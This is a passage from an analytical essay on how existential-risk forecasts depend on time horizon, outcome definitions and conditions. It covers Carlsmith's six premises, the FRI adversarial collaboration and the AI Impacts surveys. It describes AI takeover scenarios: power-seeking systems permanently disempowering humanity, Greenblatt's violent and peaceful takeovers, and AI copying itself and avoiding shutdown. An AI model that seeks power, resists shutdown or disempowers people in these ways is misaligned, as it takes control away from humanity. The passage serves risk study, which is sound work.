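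He makes a related point about biosecurity. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie valued preventing biological catastrophes, they assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. If other dangers pose a constant combined risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. In the most favourable of their three models, this would raise the cost of saving a year of life from $0.125–$5 to $50–$200.

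The arithmetic is sound, but it treats the rate as constant and known. Suppose someone puts the risk this century at 20%. She is 90% confident that it will stay at 20% in every later century, and gives a 10% chance that it will drop to practically zero. Her estimate of the chance that humanity survives 100 centuries is then 8%, almost all of it from the possibility that the risk drops. Compounding her average rate would give about two in a billion.

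People who reduce risk this century only have to help humanity reach that later safety, not bring it about themselves. If she accepts Bostrom's other numbers, cutting this century's risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> is worth about 10<sup>7</sup> lives on her view, which is a tenth of his figure but still a great many. Thorstad's argument does show that she needs a reason for the 10%. Replacing it with one in a million would remove nearly all of the value that Bostrom claimed.

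If most of today's existential risk comes from a transition to advanced AI that humanity has to survive only once, risk per century would be an awkward unit. Suppose a forecaster thinks the transition has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe when it happens, but has almost no idea when that will be. She gives advanced AI a 1/2 chance of arriving in the first century, a 1/3 chance in the second if it hasn't arrived yet, then 1/4, and so on. The risk is then 5% in the first century, 1.7% in the second, 0.8% in the third and still 0.09% in the tenth. She can't name a century by which the danger will be over, but the total never exceeds 10%, and that figure is more useful than the risk in any single century.

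But risk can continue after a transition. Humanity survived the invention of nuclear weapons, but the weapons still exist, and the danger has risen and fallen with international politics ever since. Advanced AI could be similar. Even if the first system behaves well, later ones might not, or someone might use one to build weapons.

Adding a leftover hazard to the worked example shows how much depends on this. Let advanced AI arrive in 2050 for certain, with q still at 10%:

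| Yearly risk after arrival | Total by 2100 | Total over 1,000 years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 10.4% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 14.4% | 66% |

For the rest of this century, the risk remaining after the transition makes little difference, so the transition model is a reasonable approximation even if it is not quite right. Over a thousand years, a remaining risk of 0.1% a year raises the total to almost the 68% that constant hazard gave. The 10% ceiling therefore holds over that period only if the risk after a safe transition stays very close to zero.

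Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted in *Duration of the time of perils*, thinks such a world is quite likely within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects wealth and technology to protect people against natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation to stop biological threats, and small local supply chains to recover after a disruption. Most of these defences protect against mass killing and would do less against a permanent dictatorship, which could use the same technology to protect itself.

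### Models with a dangerous period

Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils" describes a period in which humanity can destroy itself and has not yet learned how to prevent it. Models of such a period fall between those that assume a constant hazard and those that place the risk in a single transition, because the hazard rate rises, stays high for a while and then changes again.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, built one for engineered pandemics. He started from the XPT's forecasts of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity and worked out the average yearly rates:

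| Pandemic killing over 1% | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Natural, experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

The experts' rate for engineered pandemics nearly doubles after 2030 and then falls by a factor of seven. By that measure, engineered pandemics look more like a passing danger than AI does, although writers often treat them as a continuing risk. Clancy calls this weak evidence. Most of the changes are smaller than the spread of opinion within each group, and there were only 14 biosecurity experts. The experts' rate for natural pandemics also rises and falls, which is another reason for caution.

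A low rate late in the century may be due to some forecasters thinking that AI will have transformed the world by then, or that some other catastrophe will have come first, rather than to people expecting pathogens to become harder to misuse. Clancy therefore adjusts the forecasts upwards to estimate the risk in a world that still works much as it does today. He then looks for a yearly risk, and a date when it steps up, that would fit the adjusted figures.

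For the experts, he chooses a step up in annual risk around 2037. From then on, an engineered pathogen has a 0.0228% chance of causing human extinction each year, compared with roughly zero before. For the superforecasters, the step comes around 2038 and the annual chance rises to 0.0002%. He presents these values as consistent with the forecasts, but the participants did not state them.

In Clancy's model, the danger lasts until the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply. He puts the chance of such a change at about 2% a year, made up of 1.6 percentage points for transformative AI, 0.3 for a major economic break and 0.08 for extinction from causes other than AI. At that rate, there is an even chance of such a change within about 34 years.

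The total risk is then the chance that extinction comes before humanity leaves the dangerous period some other way. This is h/(h + x), where h is the yearly chance of extinction and x is the yearly chance of leaving some other way. With the experts' 0.0228% for h and Clancy's 2% for x, the total risk is 1.1%. Clancy also derived a lower exit rate, between 0.05% and 0.7% a year, from the XPT's own forecasts. At 0.2%, near the middle of that range, the total risk rises to 10%. Both results use the same estimate of the yearly danger from pathogens and differ only in how long the danger is expected to last. Leaving the period doesn't necessarily mean reaching safety, because an AI takeover would also count as leaving.

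Clancy's model is close to a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving from one state to another in any given year is fixed and depends only on the current state. The first worked example fits the same pattern. Advanced AI has a 2.2% chance of arriving each year until it does. One arrival in ten leads to catastrophe and the other nine lead to safety, and both outcomes are permanent. This gives a risk of catastrophe of 4.1% by 2050 and 8% by 2100, almost exactly the original figures. Constant hazard is therefore a reasonable assumption for the arrival of AI, and the mistake was to apply it to the catastrophe itself.

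More elaborate chains can return to earlier states. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* has separate states for preindustrial technology, industrial technology, the period since 1945 and a later period of new perils. A nuclear war could send civilisation back to an earlier state. It would then have to pass through the dangerous states again, so there could be several transitions instead of one, each with its own risk.

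A model's structure can affect its estimate more than the forecasts that go into it. Sepulveda-Jimenez compared three models of the chance that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. The first included a time of perils, the second was a Markov chain with competing risks, and the third made the hazard depend on how technology and governance develop. He fitted all three to the XPT's forecasts of extinction by 2100. Their median estimates ranged from about 1% to about 49%, a spread wider than the uncertainty within any one model. Nearly all of that spread came from the choice of structure.

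Forecasts that stop in 2100 can do little to narrow that range, since models that give similar risks for this century can give different risks for the next nine. The forecasts were also about extinction, while the models were about collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez included a parameter for the relation between the two, but he learned almost nothing about it from fitting the models.

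## A study that lengthened the period and widened the outcome

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up the XPT with a smaller study that asked about the next thousand years as well as this century. It recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk from AI and had them examine their disagreement together for eight weeks, a method called adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two sides were very far apart on the question they had come to discuss, but much closer on some related ones.

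### Participants and question

All 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. The organisers expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. The organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them is not an estimate of the gap between experts and forecasters in general. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction was only about eight times the superforecasters'.

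Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

They argued over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For this study, that meant either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which one of two things had to happen:

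- world output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years
- the human population stays below one million for at least a million years

The collapse had to begin before 2100, and the definition uses a million years to approximate "never". It is much narrower than Ord's definition because it leaves out every ruined future in which the economy and the population stay large.

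Even people who spent weeks on the question could misjudge what it covered. One sceptic raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly because they realised that a disaster this century would count even if humanity did not die out until 2120 or 2220. They later lowered it to 0.2%, partly because they worked out that output below $1 trillion would be a fall of more than 99% and would probably mean that at least 85% of people had died.

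Eight weeks of discussion changed the medians only a little. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them citing the reaction of governments and the public to AI. Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. The best they found was whether evaluators would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 points.

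### The same people on other outcomes

Changing the question made far more difference than discussing it. These are the medians for four versions:

| Harm caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptical | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | about 170 | 19.9 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
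| Any of a wider set of severe harms before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of the same set over 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

For the outcome in the second row, it mostly doesn't matter whether a few people in remote places would survive. The ratio falls from about 170 to 32, which is still very large. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about more than whether those few would survive.

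The medians suggest that the factor of 170 is the product of two smaller differences. If nearly every existential catastrophe would involve the death of 60% of humanity, the concerned group's figures imply that about 63% of disasters that deadly would become existential catastrophes, while the sceptics' figures imply 12%, a difference of about five times. The other factor, 32, is the difference in how likely each group thinks a disaster that deadly is. As in the XPT, most of the disagreement is about whether AI will kill a large share of humanity.

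The wider set came from a survey that one of the participants suggested. It covered six outcomes: extinction through human misuse of AI, extinction that an AI brings about intentionally, accidental extinction, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and very low well-being caused either by misuse or by AI without human direction. Well-being counted as very low if people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.7 in 2020–2022. The population or well-being did not have to stay low for any minimum time, so the set includes disasters from which humanity would recover.

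Widening the outcome brings the two groups closer only if we compare them by ratio. In percentage points, they are further apart on the wider set before 2100 than on existential catastrophe. Only the longer period reduces the gap in points, from 27 to 10. Whether the groups "largely agree" about broader harms therefore depends on the measure as well as the outcome and the period.

### Different dates for the harm

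The survey also asked when the harm would come. The yearly rates below assume that each answer refers to the first harm of this kind:

| Wider set of harms | Concerned | Sceptical | Yearly rate, concerned | Yearly rate, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.56% | 0.10% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.002% | 0.035% |

The concerned group expected nearly all of the risk to come before 2100. The sceptics gave four times the concerned group's probability for the 22nd century and 20 times its probability for the eight centuries after that.

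The concerned group's rate falls by a factor of almost 300, as expected for a transition risk. The sceptics' rate changes much less, though after 2200 it falls to about a quarter of its peak. Neither group's answers fit a constant hazard. Extending their forecasts for 2100 to a thousand years at a constant rate would give 99.6% for the concerned group and 64% for the sceptics, but they gave 40% and 30%.

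The groups agreed that powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would probably arrive this century. The median chance of it by 2100 was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But when the organisers asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "Never".

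The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting centuries between the two events. Some important tasks might still need people, much as self-driving cars still struggle with unusual situations. Robots might lag far behind software, which would make it hard for an AI to take control of physical resources. People might also decide not to use what they had built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group. One sceptic said their own view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

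A forecast of 0.12% by 2100 is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks AI is safe. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) makes this its main point, writing that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. That summary gets the period right, but "catastrophe" may suggest mass death. In the answers for 2100, the only period for which the survey asked about each harm separately, most of the sceptics' risk was something else:

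| Harm before 2100 | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, all three routes | 15.5% | under 0.1% |
| Population falls by half or more, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, without either of the above | 3% | 6.5% |

(These figures add up the medians for the separate outcomes, which for the concerned group come to less than the 35% it gave for the whole set.)

The sceptics thought very low well-being was more likely than the concerned group did. One of the survey's examples of this outcome was a state that uses AI for oppressive surveillance of the whole world. When the two groups give similar totals for the wider set of outcomes, they may be forecasting largely different events.

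### What the comparison leaves open

Going from 20% against 0.12% to 40% against 30% changes both the period and the outcome. The answers for the wider set of outcomes before 2100 help to separate the two changes. With the period fixed, widening the outcome cuts the ratio from about 170 to 4.6, and lengthening the period then cuts it to 1.3. But nobody asked the participants about existential catastrophe over 1,000 years, so we can't tell what lengthening the period alone would have done. The ratio would fall a long way if the sceptics expect extinction to become much more likely once AI has displaced humans, but it might hardly move if they still mostly fear bad government and misery in later centuries.

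The 1,000-year questions also came with the condition that nothing other than AI had made humanity extinct. This condition makes little difference up to 2100 for someone who thinks other extinction risks are small, but it could make a large difference over 1,000 years.

The sceptics' figure of 30% depends on the method used to calculate it. It comes from subtracting their median of 70% for no such harm in 1,000 years from 100%. Adding their medians for the three periods instead gives 39.6%, almost the same as the concerned group's 39% by that method. The sceptics' two totals differ because the median for each question can come from a different person. The groups still differ by a third when the total is calculated by subtraction, but they agree when it is calculated by addition. Even so, the sceptics' 70% was more optimistic than the answers of at least three-quarters of the concerned participants.

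Each group had 11 people, so its median was the sixth-highest answer. The answers on either side of the concerned group's 20% median were 18% and 30%, and those on either side of the sceptics' 0.12% median were 0.1% and 0.2%. If each median shifted by one person, the ratio between them for existential catastrophe could be as low as 90 or as high as 300. The ratio of the means is only about 50, because a few sceptics gave answers far above their group's median. The highest answer among the sceptics, 2%, was very close to the lowest among the concerned participants, 2.4%.

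There is also little reason to trust anyone's forecasts for the year 3000. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most research on forecasting accuracy covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. The long-run answers are better evidence of how people think about AI than of what will happen. Even if none of the forecasts is accurate, they show that someone who is sceptical about AI risk this century can be pessimistic about later centuries.

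### Takeovers that would not count

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the study's definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He saw no reason why a typical takeover would shrink the economy or leave fewer than a million people alive. He expected AI to make the economy grow enormously, and he expected whoever was in power to keep some humans around.

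In one of Greenblatt's scenarios, AI systems seize the world by force, kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and leave the survivors a tiny share of all resources. Even a share of perhaps a billionth would be enough to support a very large population. In another, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully, respect most property and gradually earn nearly all the wealth and power, without ever finding a reason to kill people on a large scale. Greenblatt accepted that some people would not find the peaceful scenario so bad, since everyone alive could live a full and comfortable life. He counted it because humanity would have lost control of its long-term future.

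The violent scenario would count under the study's question about mass death if it killed more than 60% of people. Even in the wider set of severe harms, the peaceful scenario would count only if people's lives became miserable.

Multiplying other people's forecasts by four would not correct for this. It would turn the concerned group's 20% into 80%, and Greenblatt acknowledged that the group did not seem to share his view, since its forecast for the death of most of humanity was only 32%. One concerned participant cut their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people survive, and put the chance of such a takeover at 10%. For that person, the definition left out about 15% of the total risk from extinction and takeover, whereas for Greenblatt it left out about 75% of the risk from takeover.

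The researchers replied that they had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but after interviewing experts they could not find satisfactory criteria for scoring an unrecoverable dystopia or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Their concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk, and the researchers interpreted the forecasts as showing that this was largely true for the people in the study. They had added the question about AI displacing humans partly to explore takeover, but they agreed that it was highly imperfect because a future in which people happily chose to follow AI systems' advice would also count.

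Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. The authors thought this was a promising direction. He added that the question would have to exclude AI systems that people had deliberately chosen as their successors, unless those people would regret the choice in hindsight. A panel could judge the first part by looking at who controls the weapons, the economy and the police. For the second part, it would have to judge whether people would have regretted their choice if they had known how it would turn out.

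## Estimates that assume something has already happened

For the thousand-year questions, participants in the adversarial collaboration had to assume that nothing other than AI had made humanity extinct. Their answers are conditional estimates, meaning probabilities that apply only if something else is true. Many of the best-known figures for AI are also conditional, and they are misleading when people repeat the percentage without the condition.

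*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three recent estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no stated time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

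Williams could be the least worried of the three about what will actually happen, even though his figure is the highest and covers the shortest stated period. If he thought there was a 90% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 7%.

### From a conditional estimate to a forecast

Let C be a catastrophe, A the condition, and P(C | A) the chance of C if A holds. The overall chance of the catastrophe is

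P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A)

The law of total probability combines conditional estimates into an overall one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2070. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AGI arrives by 2070 and at 1% if it doesn't, because AGI might arrive later or a weaker system might cause a catastrophe. Her overall estimate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1%, or 6.4%. A colleague who shares both conditional estimates but gives AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2070 should have an overall estimate of 2.8%.

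The transition model, which calculates the risk as the chance that advanced AI arrives times q, is the same formula without the second half. It assumes that AI can't cause a catastrophe before advanced AI arrives.

Readers can infer little about the overall risk from a conditional estimate unless the forecaster also gives the probability of the condition and the risk if it isn't met. If Williams gave even odds on regulation or a slowdown, his 70% would contribute 35 percentage points to his overall estimate. The opposite case could add between 0 and 50 points, so the total could be anywhere from 35% to 85%.

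Two people can also give the same overall estimate for opposite reasons. One might be sure that AGI is coming and put the risk of existential catastrophe at 6% if it does, while another gives AGI a 10% chance of coming and puts the risk at 60% if it does. Both would publish 6%, but if AGI arrived, the second person's estimate would rise to 60% and the first's would stay the same.

### Carlsmith's six premises

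The best-known estimate built from conditional steps comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. It concerns systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

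His argument has six premises about the period to 2070. The probability of each one assumes that all the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
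| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The figures in the middle column are easy to misquote. Carlsmith's 40% chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 assumes that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. His overall estimate, without that assumption, is 5.4%.

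If we grant Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, his final figure rises from 5.1% to 7.9% (5.1% divided by 65%). If we also grant the second, it rises to 9.9%. Both calculations assume that the later probabilities stay the same, although they might rise if APS systems come early and leave less time to prepare.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. Expecting APS systems sooner can't explain the whole increase, because even certainty about the first premise would raise the estimate to only 7.9%. Unless he made a larger allowance for scenarios outside the six premises, he must have raised the probability of at least one later premise. If he kept the first premise at 65%, the new figure implies a risk of more than 15% once APS systems are feasible.

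*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, uses Carlsmith's original 5% to show how far a condition can move an estimate. The Future Fund's own figure was 15%, but it was conditional on AI having been invented and had no 2070 deadline. Granting Carlsmith's first premise narrows the gap from a factor of three to a factor of two. The rest could come from catastrophes after 2070 or from real disagreement about the danger.

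### Do the steps bias the answer?

Carlsmith's method may underestimate the risk. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may assign too little probability to the later ones. They also tend to avoid numbers close to 100%, and each extra premise then lowers the product. Catastrophes can also happen even if not all six premises are true, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than because of a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

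He tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%, but this is a weak check because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. The essay for the Future Fund's contest contains a better check. Its author asked 42 people for a probability at each step, assuming that AGI had been invented, and separately for their overall estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. For the 14 people who described themselves as full or marginal experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Multiplying the steps therefore gave an answer about a fifth to a quarter lower than asking directly, although the sample was small and the author admits the survey's design had some flaws.

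The same essay argues that the usual figures are too high because people reason badly about chains of uncertain steps. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and we think each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. The product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, all equally likely. The risk is below 10% in three of the four cases, but the overall probability of the catastrophe is their average, 25%. The essay's conclusion that the risk is more likely than not to be under 3% describes the typical case, like the 9% here, so it is compatible with a forecaster's much higher overall estimate.

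Carlsmith's estimate also ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high probabilities for its premises.

### A trillion dollars of damage

The first four premises multiply to about 14%. Hadshar lists this figure in a table beside the XPT's forecasts of AI killing a tenth of humanity, where it looks much more pessimistic than the superforecasters' 2.13%. Hadshar gives the premises in a footnote, but a reader who looks only at the table would wrongly think that Carlsmith gave a 14% chance of this happening by 2070.

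His fourth premise requires a trillion dollars in damage but no deaths. That threshold is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost and somewhat more than his figure of $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19, which killed well under 1% of the world's population, cost the United States alone $16 trillion, or sixteen times his threshold.

An AI that killed 800 million people while seeking power would do more than a trillion dollars of damage, so 14% is an upper limit on the chance of that happening in the way Carlsmith describes. The 14% doesn't set a lower limit, because even permanent disempowerment could happen without mass death. His chain also leaves out disasters in which people misuse AI that they control. The 14% can't be converted into a forecast of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people unless Carlsmith also says how many deaths he expects.

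Hadshar's table has a similar mismatch a few rows down, where Carlsmith's 5% for existential catastrophe appears beside forecasts of extinction.

### If AGI arrives by 2070

The XPT's follow-up survey shows how much forecasts of extinction from AI rise when people assume that AGI arrives by 2070. These are the medians for extinction by 2100, with the tournament's unconditional figures recalculated for the people who answered the survey:

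| | Unconditional | If AGI arrives by 2070 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 4.4 times |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% | 3 times |

The recalculation matters because the survey's respondents had been less worried than the tournament's participants as a whole, whose medians were 0.38% and 3%. Comparing the superforecasters' 1% with 0.38% would make the increase look 2.6-fold.

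The figures also limit the probability these forecasters could have given to AGI arriving by 2070. Someone who puts the risk at 0.225% overall, and at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, can give AGI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by then, because 22.5% of 1% is already 0.225%. For someone with the experts' figures, the limit is 33%. It would be lower for anyone who thought AI could cause extinction even if AGI had not arrived by 2070.

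The experts' median is about nine times the superforecasters' on the unconditional question, and six times when both groups assume AGI. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how dangerous AGI would be, with only a factor of about 1.5 due to disagreement about whether it will arrive in time. But these are group medians, and the experts' median was only 3% under the survey's alternative condition, transformative AI by 2070. Using that figure would cut the conditional ratio to three.

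The follow-up question was also about human extinction but didn't include the tournament's threshold of 5,000 people, so anyone who took extinction to mean the death of everyone should have given a slightly lower answer. The wording Hadshar quotes also doesn't limit the cause to AI. Hadshar presents the answers as AI extinction risk, and most respondents probably read the question that way, but anyone who included nuclear war or pandemics would have given a higher answer. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%, the same as their answer to the follow-up.

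### The AI Impacts questions

The AI Impacts surveys of machine learning researchers include four questions about the probability of doom, with different conditions and deadlines, but newspapers often report a single probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording and results for the 2023 edition.

For one question, researchers must assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divide a probability of 100% among several long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad.

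The other three ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asks for the chance that future AI advances will cause it, and another adds the words "within the next 100 years". A third asks for the chance that humans' inability to control future advanced AI will cause it. Each researcher answered the question about machine intelligence and one of these three, chosen at random:

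| Question | Deadline | Assumes advanced AI? | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of machine intelligence is extremely bad | None | Yes | 5% | 9.0% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | None | No | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | None | No | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 100 years | No | 5% | 14.4% |

The third question doesn't ask people to assume that advanced AI will be developed, though its wording might lead some to do so. Its answers are also too high to be consistent with the second row, because extinction from losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. No researcher contradicted themselves, since nobody answered both questions. Perhaps the mention of losing control made a disaster easier to imagine.

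The condition and the deadline also don't have the effects one would expect. Assuming advanced AI should, if anything, raise the probability of catastrophe, yet the only question with that assumption has the lowest mean. That question had people divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, which may have led them to assign less to the bad ones. The deadline lowers the mean by only 1.8 percentage points and leaves the median unchanged. Two groups of this size could differ by that much by chance, so we can't tell from the answers how much risk the researchers see after the next century.

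The edition of the survey published in September 2026 uses answers researchers gave in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Their median for the general question, which has no deadline and doesn't assume advanced AI, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean rose less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents often answer 5% or 10%, so the median can double when a few of them move from one to the other. Opinions still varied widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%.

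Portfolio also reports a combined average of 18.2% for three versions of the question, based on 1,489 answers. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that AI Impacts repeats most of its questions from one edition to the next. If the three versions are the ones from 2023, the average combines one question about the next 100 years with two that have no deadline, so it can't be converted to any other period.

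In 2023, the survey's forecasts gave a 50% chance that machine intelligence would arrive by 2047. Multiplying that by the conditional question's mean of 9.0% gives a 4.5% chance that machine intelligence will arrive by then and turn out extremely badly in the long run. This is not the chance of a catastrophe by 2047, because the bad outcome could come after that, perhaps centuries later. The arrival forecasts are also conditional, because researchers had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expects a serious war or a ban on AI research should give a later date.

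### A nuclear war and what follows it

People make the same mistake with other threats when they treat the chance of a nuclear war as the chance that a nuclear war ends civilisation. The risk is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that the war would end civilisation if it happened.

Aird keeps conditional estimates on a separate sheet of his database, but he had to calculate some entries on the main sheet himself by multiplying two figures. For the 80,000 Hours careers site, Peter McIntyre put the chance of a significant nuclear war at 2–20%. Aird multiplied this by 30%, the share of humanity's future potential that such a war would destroy, to get 0.6–6%. Similarly, he multiplied Roman Duda's 0.5–10% chance of extreme climate change by about 20% to get 0.1–2%. Quoting the chance of either event as the existential risk would overstate that risk several times over. The products are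 expected losses of potential, like Christiano's 10%, rather than probabilities of a catastrophe.

McIntyre's period is also uncertain, because he wrote "200 years" but Aird suspects he may have meant 100. If he meant 200, his 2–20% becomes about 1–11% per century, assuming a constant hazard, and the product falls to about 0.3–3%.

The probabilities being multiplied must also refer to the same kind of war. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon this century, a 10% chance that this leads to a full-scale war, and a 5% chance that a full-scale war ends civilisation. The risk of civilisation ending this way is 0.2%. Multiplying the 40% by the 5% gives 2%, which is ten times too high, because the 5% applies only to full-scale wars.

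Nuclear estimates differ most over what a war would lead to. McIntyre estimates that a significant nuclear war would destroy 30% of humanity's potential, while Pamlin and Armstrong's figures imply that only one in a thousand of the nuclear wars they consider would lead to infinite impact. If we treat infinite impact as the loss of everything, a 10% chance of war gives an expected loss of 3% using McIntyre's estimate and 0.01% using Pamlin and Armstrong's.

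Carlsmith's chain can be divided in the same way. His 14% is the chance of the event. If it happens, the last two premises, 40% and 95%, give a 38% chance that it ends in existential catastrophe, so the overall chance is about 5%. His 14% can be compared with the chance of a nuclear war, and his 5% with the chance that a nuclear war happens and ends civilisation. A table that puts his 5% beside the chance of a nuclear war understates the relative risk from AI.

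### Whether anyone responds

Assumptions about what people will do are often the hardest conditions to notice. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, for example, is about half what he would give under business as usual, because he expects people to respond to the risks.

Carlsmith's estimates also allow for people responding to the danger. He gives his fourth premise only 65% partly because he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and his 40% for the fifth includes the chance that the world responds effectively after a trillion dollars of damage. Williams's 70% leaves out such efforts, as do the business-as-usual figures from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* keeps the business-as-usual condition in its summary.

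Comparing a business-as-usual estimate for one threat with an estimate for another that assumes the response we expect exaggerates the relative danger of the first. Suppose the risk from AI is 20% under business as usual and 10% with the expected response, while the corresponding figures for engineered pandemics are 6% and 3%. AI is about 3.3 times as dangerous as pandemics if both estimates make the same assumption. But it looks 6.7 times as dangerous if only the pandemic estimate assumes the expected response, and 1.7 times as dangerous if only the AI estimate does.

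Doubling each of Ord's figures would not reliably remove this bias, because his factor of two applies to the total and he might expect a much stronger response to some threats than to others. Business as usual also differs between threats. For nuclear war it includes decades of treaties, hotlines and military caution, while for AI it may include only a few years of voluntary commitments and new laws.

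Ord's total is compatible with different views about how likely a response is and how well it would work. If the risk is 1 in 3 without extra effort and 1 in 6 overall, he could think there is an even chance of a response that removes all the risk, or he could be certain of a response that removes half of it. The first view gives people much more reason to make sure the response happens.

A low forecast can also depend on the policies that people use it to argue against. One reader of Hanania's article suggested that some optimists about AI expect governments to ban or tightly restrict it. If so, their low estimates would not be an argument against regulation, because these optimists would give higher estimates if they expected no regulation.

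Nor can we measure how much a policy helps by comparing forecasts with and without it. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and that regulation would halve the risk in either case:

| | Chance of regulation | Risk without regulation | Risk with regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| AI is fairly safe | 10% | 4% | 2% |

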